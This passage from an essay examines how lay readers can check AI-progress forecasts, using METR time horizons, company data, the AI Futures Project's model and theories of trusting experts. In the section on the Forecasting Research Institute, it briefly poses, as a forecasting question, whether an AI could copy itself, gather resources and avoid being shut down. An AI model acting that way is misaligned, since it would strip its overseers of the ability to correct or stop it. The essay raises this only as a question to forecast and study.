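Confidence also rose, by an average of 0.30 on a five-point scale and by 0.80 among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. It could equally be the easiness effect, since newcomers had heard one articulate case and knew few objections to it. They also had the most to learn, so a large change may have been justified. The survey didn't measure what anyone had understood, so it can't separate these possibilities. It also had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and the two people on stage wrote the study.

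Some evidence suggests that a short explanation of AI can improve what people do. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes long. Each video gave the same brief account of how language models learn from data, then presented the models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video also explained how the models produce text. In an experiment with 604 people, those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. This gain in vigilance is more useful than a higher rating for understanding. However, people can spot a contradiction in an answer just by reading it, while they may need other evidence to notice a weak step in a forecast.

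Explaining scaling could well raise people's confidence more than their skill, although nobody has measured both. This risk seems smallest for reading charts. The students in the Vilnius experiment read values and followed trends better after two slides, though the benefit was uneven. Lammers and colleagues improved people's estimates by having them work through the growth in steps.

Judging a whole forecast is harder, and the most memorable parts of these explanations help least with it. Few people dispute that GPT-4's training text would fill 2,000 Wikipedias. The claim that GPT-4 was as able as a smart high-schooler sounds like a measurement but is heavily disputed. A person could remember both and still have no idea whether a model trained with a hundred times the compute could carry out a cyberattack by itself.

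Rozenblit and Keil's method suggests a way to test what readers have learned from an explanation. After reading it, people could write down how more compute is supposed to lead to the predicted ability before rating their confidence. Someone who gets no further than "more power makes it smarter" will probably notice that their account is incomplete. The test should also include an unfamiliar case, as in Chromik and colleagues' study. Readers could look at a new forecast and say which of its conclusions would fail if compute stopped growing.

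Campaigners have less reason to run such a test, because they want people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise them. Messages about risks to jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers argue that exponential growth bias is part of the reason, and that it makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to the public. Their test can't establish this, because it compared topics and didn't measure people's grasp of exponential growth. A parent may understand exponential growth and still care more about what a chatbot says to their child. A message could also score well on a test like theirs while leaving people much surer than they had reason to be.

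## How much of a forecast a non-specialist can check

Anyone with a calculator can extend the line on METR's chart. In January 2026, for example, a reader could have estimated in a few minutes when an AI model would reach a time horizon of one month, which METR counts as 167 working hours. Knowing how far to trust that estimate is harder, because the calculation depends on numbers and assumptions that most readers have to take from someone else.

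### A date from a chart

The best model METR had measured by then was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A working month is about 35 times as long. Five doublings multiply a number by 32, so reaching a month takes about 5.1 doublings.

The reader then needs a doubling time. In his January list of misreadings for METR, Thomas Kwa put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. He added that horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, which works out to a doubling every 3.5 months. That is close to the 3.6 months in reports of METR's November 2026 update. A one-month horizon is 36 months away if the doubling time is seven months, and 18 months away if it is 3.6 months.

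The starting point is uncertain too. Repeating the sum from both ends of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, and counting from the model's release, gives these dates:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 7 months each | Date at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min | 6.5 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
| 4 h 49 min | 5.1 | November 2028 | June 2027 |
| 20 h 25 min | 3.0 | August 2027 | October 2026 |

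The dates span almost three years, and the uncertainty about one model's score affects them as much as the choice of doubling time. Kwa took his own date, 2030, from the long-run trend line. Opus 4.5 was already well above that line, so a reader who starts from the latest model gets a date more than a year earlier with nearly the same doubling time.

The next measurement did little to show which rate was right. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. The slow rate predicted about 6 hours by then, and the fast rate about 8. Both are within METR's interval, which started at 5.3 hours.

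By November 2026 the predictions from the two rates had moved far enough apart to compare. A seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of 16 hours after a year, and Kwa's sixfold growth in nine months gives 52. Leading models could by then do tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, so the fast rate was much closer. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks. Reaching a working month from 40 hours takes two more doublings, which would happen in the summer of 2027 at the fast rate and in early 2028 at the slow one. The choice of doubling time now shifts the predicted date by about seven months, down from 17.

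Specialists also found this year hard to predict. In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. After Opus 4.6, she decided this was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute. By November it hadn't slowed. A non-specialist who had noticed the word "sixfold" and assumed that growth would continue at that rate would have done about as well as either forecast.

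### What the arithmetic leaves open

Readers can check the number of doublings and many similar claims for themselves. According to *METR Time Horizons*, two years of 3.5-month doublings would produce horizons about ten times longer than two years of seven-month doublings. Two years contain about 6.9 of the shorter doublings and 3.4 of the longer ones. The difference of about 3.4 doublings is a factor of about 11, so the claim is right.

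Checking the starting horizon and the doubling time takes data. METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, and Nguyen and Fithian used these to redo the analysis, as did ErnestScribbler. Most people can't do this, but they can see whether the results from people outside METR are similar to METR's, and the doubling times are. Nobody can redo all of the work. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others (METR, 2026).

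Readers can see a few weaknesses without any technical knowledge. In his critique for Transformer, Nathan Witkin points out that METR paid the people it timed by the hour. They could earn bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the main one, so most had a reason to take their time. Anyone who has been paid by the hour can follow that objection, but can't say how much the pay scheme affected the results. Witkin also found a comparison in METR's paper in which the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors.

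A reader can work out that if every human time were 5 to 18 times too long, the horizons would be too long by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. The one-month date would then come 16 to 29 months later at the slow rate and 8 to 15 months later at the fast one. But whether the times are too long depends on whether the forecast is about replacing a project's own engineers or newcomers to it.

The hardest question is what a one-month horizon would mean. Cotra doubts that many tasks take a month in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour. She compares large software projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred 30-second tasks. If that is right, models that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by splitting them up, and reaching 167 hours, or one working month, would make no special difference. She suspects that splitting projects up won't fully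 work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Kwa adds that people usually do month-long jobs together, and METR's tasks involve no collaboration.

Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more general objection in *General capability*. He argues that to say AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall", we need a scale on which each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. He thinks no measure of AI has this property. Nguyen and Fithian's work supports him, since they found that some tenfold increases in task length are much easier than others. We can still forecast when the horizon will reach 167 hours, because that date is defined on METR's own scale, but the objection does affect any claim that the second half of the rise will represent as much progress as the first.

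Test results may not carry over to ordinary work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up. Until recently, anyone who wanted to know whether it had could only guess.

### Naam's comparison with company data

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report subtitled "The jagged frontier", gave figures for how well its agents do on work inside the company. Google had begun to publish similar data. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared both with what the best-known extrapolations would predict. Naam used the 80% time horizon. These are the ratios between the predicted horizon and the one on companies' real work:

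| Prediction | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| Same models, projected from their benchmark scores | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
| Best models on 1 September 2026, projected the same way | 133 times longer | 177 times longer |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times longer | 114 times longer |

The second row is based on a projected horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing by the ratios gives real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that the extrapolations badly mislead people about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

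His ratios need careful reading because the 26.7 hours is an estimate, not a direct measurement. He converted scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability into time horizons, and in an addendum he answers the objection, among others, that this index may not be the ideal measure.

The 80% standard also makes the gap larger. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, without human help, complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. METR's tasks give about 40 hours at the same 50% standard, so the gap is very roughly 13 to 20 times, which is still large enough to support Naam's main point that real work is much harder for AI than tests are.

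Another objection in the addendum is that some tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks OpenAI's staff give to agents, perhaps because the ideas behind them were wrong, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its collection, but employees can't remove impossible tasks from their own work in advance.

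Readers can also convert the ratios into time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's did, companies would reach any given level about a year and a half later than extrapolated. That delay would matter a great deal to someone planning for 2027, but it wouldn't refute the forecast of rapid progress. Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolated is more damaging to the forecast, because it would mean the delay keeps getting longer. But four months is a short period for establishing a trend, and the mix of tasks that staff give to agents may have changed as the agents improved.

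The type of task may matter as much as its length. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. A single time horizon for "real work" averages over these differences, as METR's does.

Nine days before Naam's essay, Tom Davidson drew a nearly opposite conclusion from other evidence. He started from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is fairly confident that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but less sure that runaway progress would follow. For that, better AI would have to supply more research labour, the labour would have to be useful without much more compute,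 and the extra effort would have to produce better AI. He argues that a twofold speed-up without a shortage of compute rules out the view that compute is already a severe bottleneck, but that compute could become one later.

Naam and Davidson could both be right if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which is the remaining objection in Naam's addendum. Outsiders can't test this because Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

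### A model with a public record

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes a model of AI progress on its website, where visitors can change the assumptions. The model's main milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that milestone.

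One of the assumptions is whether each doubling of the horizon will be easier or harder than the last. Suppose the milestone is ten doublings away and the next one takes five months:

| Each doubling takes | Time for all ten |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 2.7 years |
| The same time | 4.2 years |
| 10% more time than the one before | 6.6 years |

The real model applies the factor to effective compute instead of months, but the effect is similar. Kwa notes that there is little data on this factor, and that changing it can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Readers can't get the factor from the chart, because a 10% change per doubling would be hard to see in measurements as noisy as METR's.

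The project knows this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it a huge weakness that people disagree so much about this assumption, and say that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to use "uplift", the number of times faster AI makes a company's programmers. A simplified version needs only three inputs:

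months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so a forecast starting in August 2026 gives May 2028. A reader can redo this with other values. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. The lowest figure from a METR experiment was 1.04, which would delay it to the spring of 2030. METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the staff are probably too generous. Anyone can follow the formula, but choosing between 1.04 and 4 takes knowledge of what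 happens inside the companies.

The forecasts have moved a good deal in a short time. These are the median dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. Some are measurements, such as METR's new task collection and a faster doubling time. Another is that Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using. A reader can calculate how much this judgement changed the forecast but can't check the judgement itself.

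The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters are. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The biggest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the company's acceleration. Using that figure, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They say they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

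Another possibility is that the estimate was too high. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times, AI's share would be only about 1.2, which would be much less surprising. The forecasters also ran several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Many of these extrapolations rely on the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

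The project has also graded its own earlier predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had predicted were growing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. The result depends on the averaging method, since grouping the predictions by category gives 58–66%, while treating each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Few forecasters publish anything so detailed about their own mistakes. The grading shows that *AI 2027* was too fast but much closer than a forecast of no change would have been.

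### Choosing whom to believe

Readers have to decide whose judgement to accept on the parts of a forecast they can't check with arithmetic. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that this is unavoidable and often rational. He wrote that if you have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, you have good reason to hold it too, even if you could never follow the expert's reasons. Experts also rely on each other. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. AI forecasters do too. Kokotajlo relies on METR, and METR relied on what Anthropic's staff showed and told it.

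Hardwig's argument helps less when experts contradict each other, as Naam and Kokotajlo do. Alvin Goldman took up that problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). He thought a novice could look at how the experts answer each other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, and each one's qualifications, track record, and interests or biases that might affect their judgment. Elizabeth Anderson, in "Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony" (2011), was more optimistic. She argued that anyone with a secondary education and access to the web can judge whether experts are qualified, honest and responsible about evidence, and whether they broadly agree. Her warning signs include conflicts of interest, avoiding peer review, and repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation.

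Anderson's main case was climate change, where these tests work well because qualified scientists overwhelmingly agree and many of the dissenters fail them. AI forecasting has no such consensus, and the leading people on both sides do fairly well on her test of responsibility. Kwa published the flaws in his own chart, Naam answers his critics and credits the forecasters he attacks with honesty, and the AI Futures Project grades itself. Readers therefore have good reason to take all of them seriously, but can't use the test to work out which of them is right.

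Counting how many experts agree doesn't work well either. Goldman pointed out that an extra expert adds little evidence if they only repeat someone else's view. Many AI forecasts start from METR's chart, so ten forecasts that extend it are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Forecasters' qualifications are hard to assess because no degree covers predicting transformative technology. An engineer who builds models may know little about how businesses adopt them, and an economist may know little about how they are trained. The introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) recommends him for having predicted the falling costs of solar power and batteries long before most people. That is a record of reading exponential trends correctly, but those trends were in prices.

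Forecasters' interests are the easiest thing for the public to notice but among the hardest to interpret. Many of the people who know most about AI work for companies whose value depends on its future, and Newsroom America notes that METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared around the time of the company's stock market flotation. A company might exaggerate progress to attract investors or play it down to avoid regulation. OpenAI's admission that its agents fail at most complex coding tasks of one kind is more believable than a boast only if we assume the company wanted to impress. Forecasters who are independent of the companies can have motives too. The AI Futures Project's November post calls for a pause in frontier AI development, so its members are campaigners as well as forecasters. Their forecasts may have led them to campaign, but a reader can't tell whether their campaigning also affects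 their forecasts.

Goldman placed most hope in track records. A novice who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day the astronomer named. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to collect this kind of evidence for AI. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts, some of them AI specialists, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting world events over shorter periods. They spent months debating risks to humanity. The typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

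Some of their shorter-term predictions can now be checked. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests, though the experts were less wrong. That is a reason to give more weight to people who expected rapid progress. But the institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Being right about mathematics competitions doesn't show that someone can predict whether people will lose control of AI, and no one has a track record of predicting extinction.

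In a second study, the institute investigated why people disagree. It paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics for about eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had changed its estimate much. They understood each other's arguments and mostly disagreed about things that would remain uncertain for decades. One of the most useful shorter-term questions they identified was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. If well-informed people didn't reach agreement after eight weeks of argument, better explanations alone are unlikely to produce agreement among the public.

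### When people can question the experts

Unlike newspaper readers, members of a citizens' assembly can ask a forecaster what would change their mind. Organisers choose the members partly by lottery, give them several days, and let them question experts with different views. Organisers of a deliberative poll do much the same with more people, and survey them before and after.

In 2019 two 18-person citizens' juries in England spent five days on whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney transplants, but thought explanations mattered as much or more for recruitment and criminal justice. They evidently understood the trade-off well enough to weigh it differently in different cases. In 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran a deliberative poll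 with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how chatbots should behave. Belgium brought together 60 residents in 2024 to advise on European AI policy.

All of these panels dealt mainly with how people should use or govern AI. Their members were not asked to judge when AI would reach some level of ability, so the panels can't show whether questioning experts makes people better at assessing forecasts. Panels are suited to decisions about values because the members' preferences are part of the answer, but those preferences have no bearing on whether a forecast is right.

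Unlike a single reader, a panel could still put the same questions to Naam and Kokotajlo on the same day. If it asked each of them what OpenAI's internal time horizon will be in July 2027, it would have two numbers to compare with the result. It could also ask Kokotajlo which of his dates would change if METR's estimate for Anthropic were 1.3, and ask Naam how much of the gap would disappear at a 50% success rate. The members would have to watch for the easiness effect, and Goldman warned that a novice may mistake quick, fluent answers for good ones. Hearing both sides over several days should reduce that risk, but confirming this would require testing the members' judgement before and after.

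### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Questioning experts wouldn't help a non-specialist check evidence that the experts aren't allowed to discuss. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which findings depended on hidden evidence, and it included a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the evidence it had seen could be interpreted in several ways.

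The company's reason is serious, since publishing a faster way to train models could intensify the race that worries many of these forecasters. But the estimate of a twofold speed-up was the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project's move to 2027, and Davidson's conclusions also depend on it. Neither they nor their readers can examine most of the evidence for it. Naam calls Anthropic's decision "irresponsible" for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

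Outsiders can work only with the parts of a forecast that are public. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew a chart from METR's assessment with different trend lines. METR had argued that Anthropic's progress was not just a single jump when its Mythos models arrived. With the new lines, a jump followed by growth 1.6 times as fast as before also fitted well. The choice of explanation matters because faster growth continues, while a jump may not happen again. METR was allowed to show too few points to settle which is right.

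METR examined an apparent acceleration in the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an ordinary explanation based on public remarks. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research at once and caught up quickly. The explanation is plausible, but gw had to guess which models some of the labels on OpenAI's chart referred to. If OpenAI published the training compute of each model, anyone could see how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs. Compute estimates for some leading models are so rough that even specialists often can't separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods.

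Companies have started to accept that this is a public question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) argues for "informed public debate" and says that people need to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories. It also announces that OpenAI has built an AI "research intern" and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Outsiders still can't verify the claim about the intern, because OpenAI chose which figures to publish and how to define an intern. Its November figures were more useful because they used a unit that people could compare with a forecast. If Anthropic published its own time horizon for real work, readers could find out with one division whether Anthropic is far enough ahead of OpenAI to reconcile Naam with Davidson. Anthropic could do this without revealing how it trains its models.
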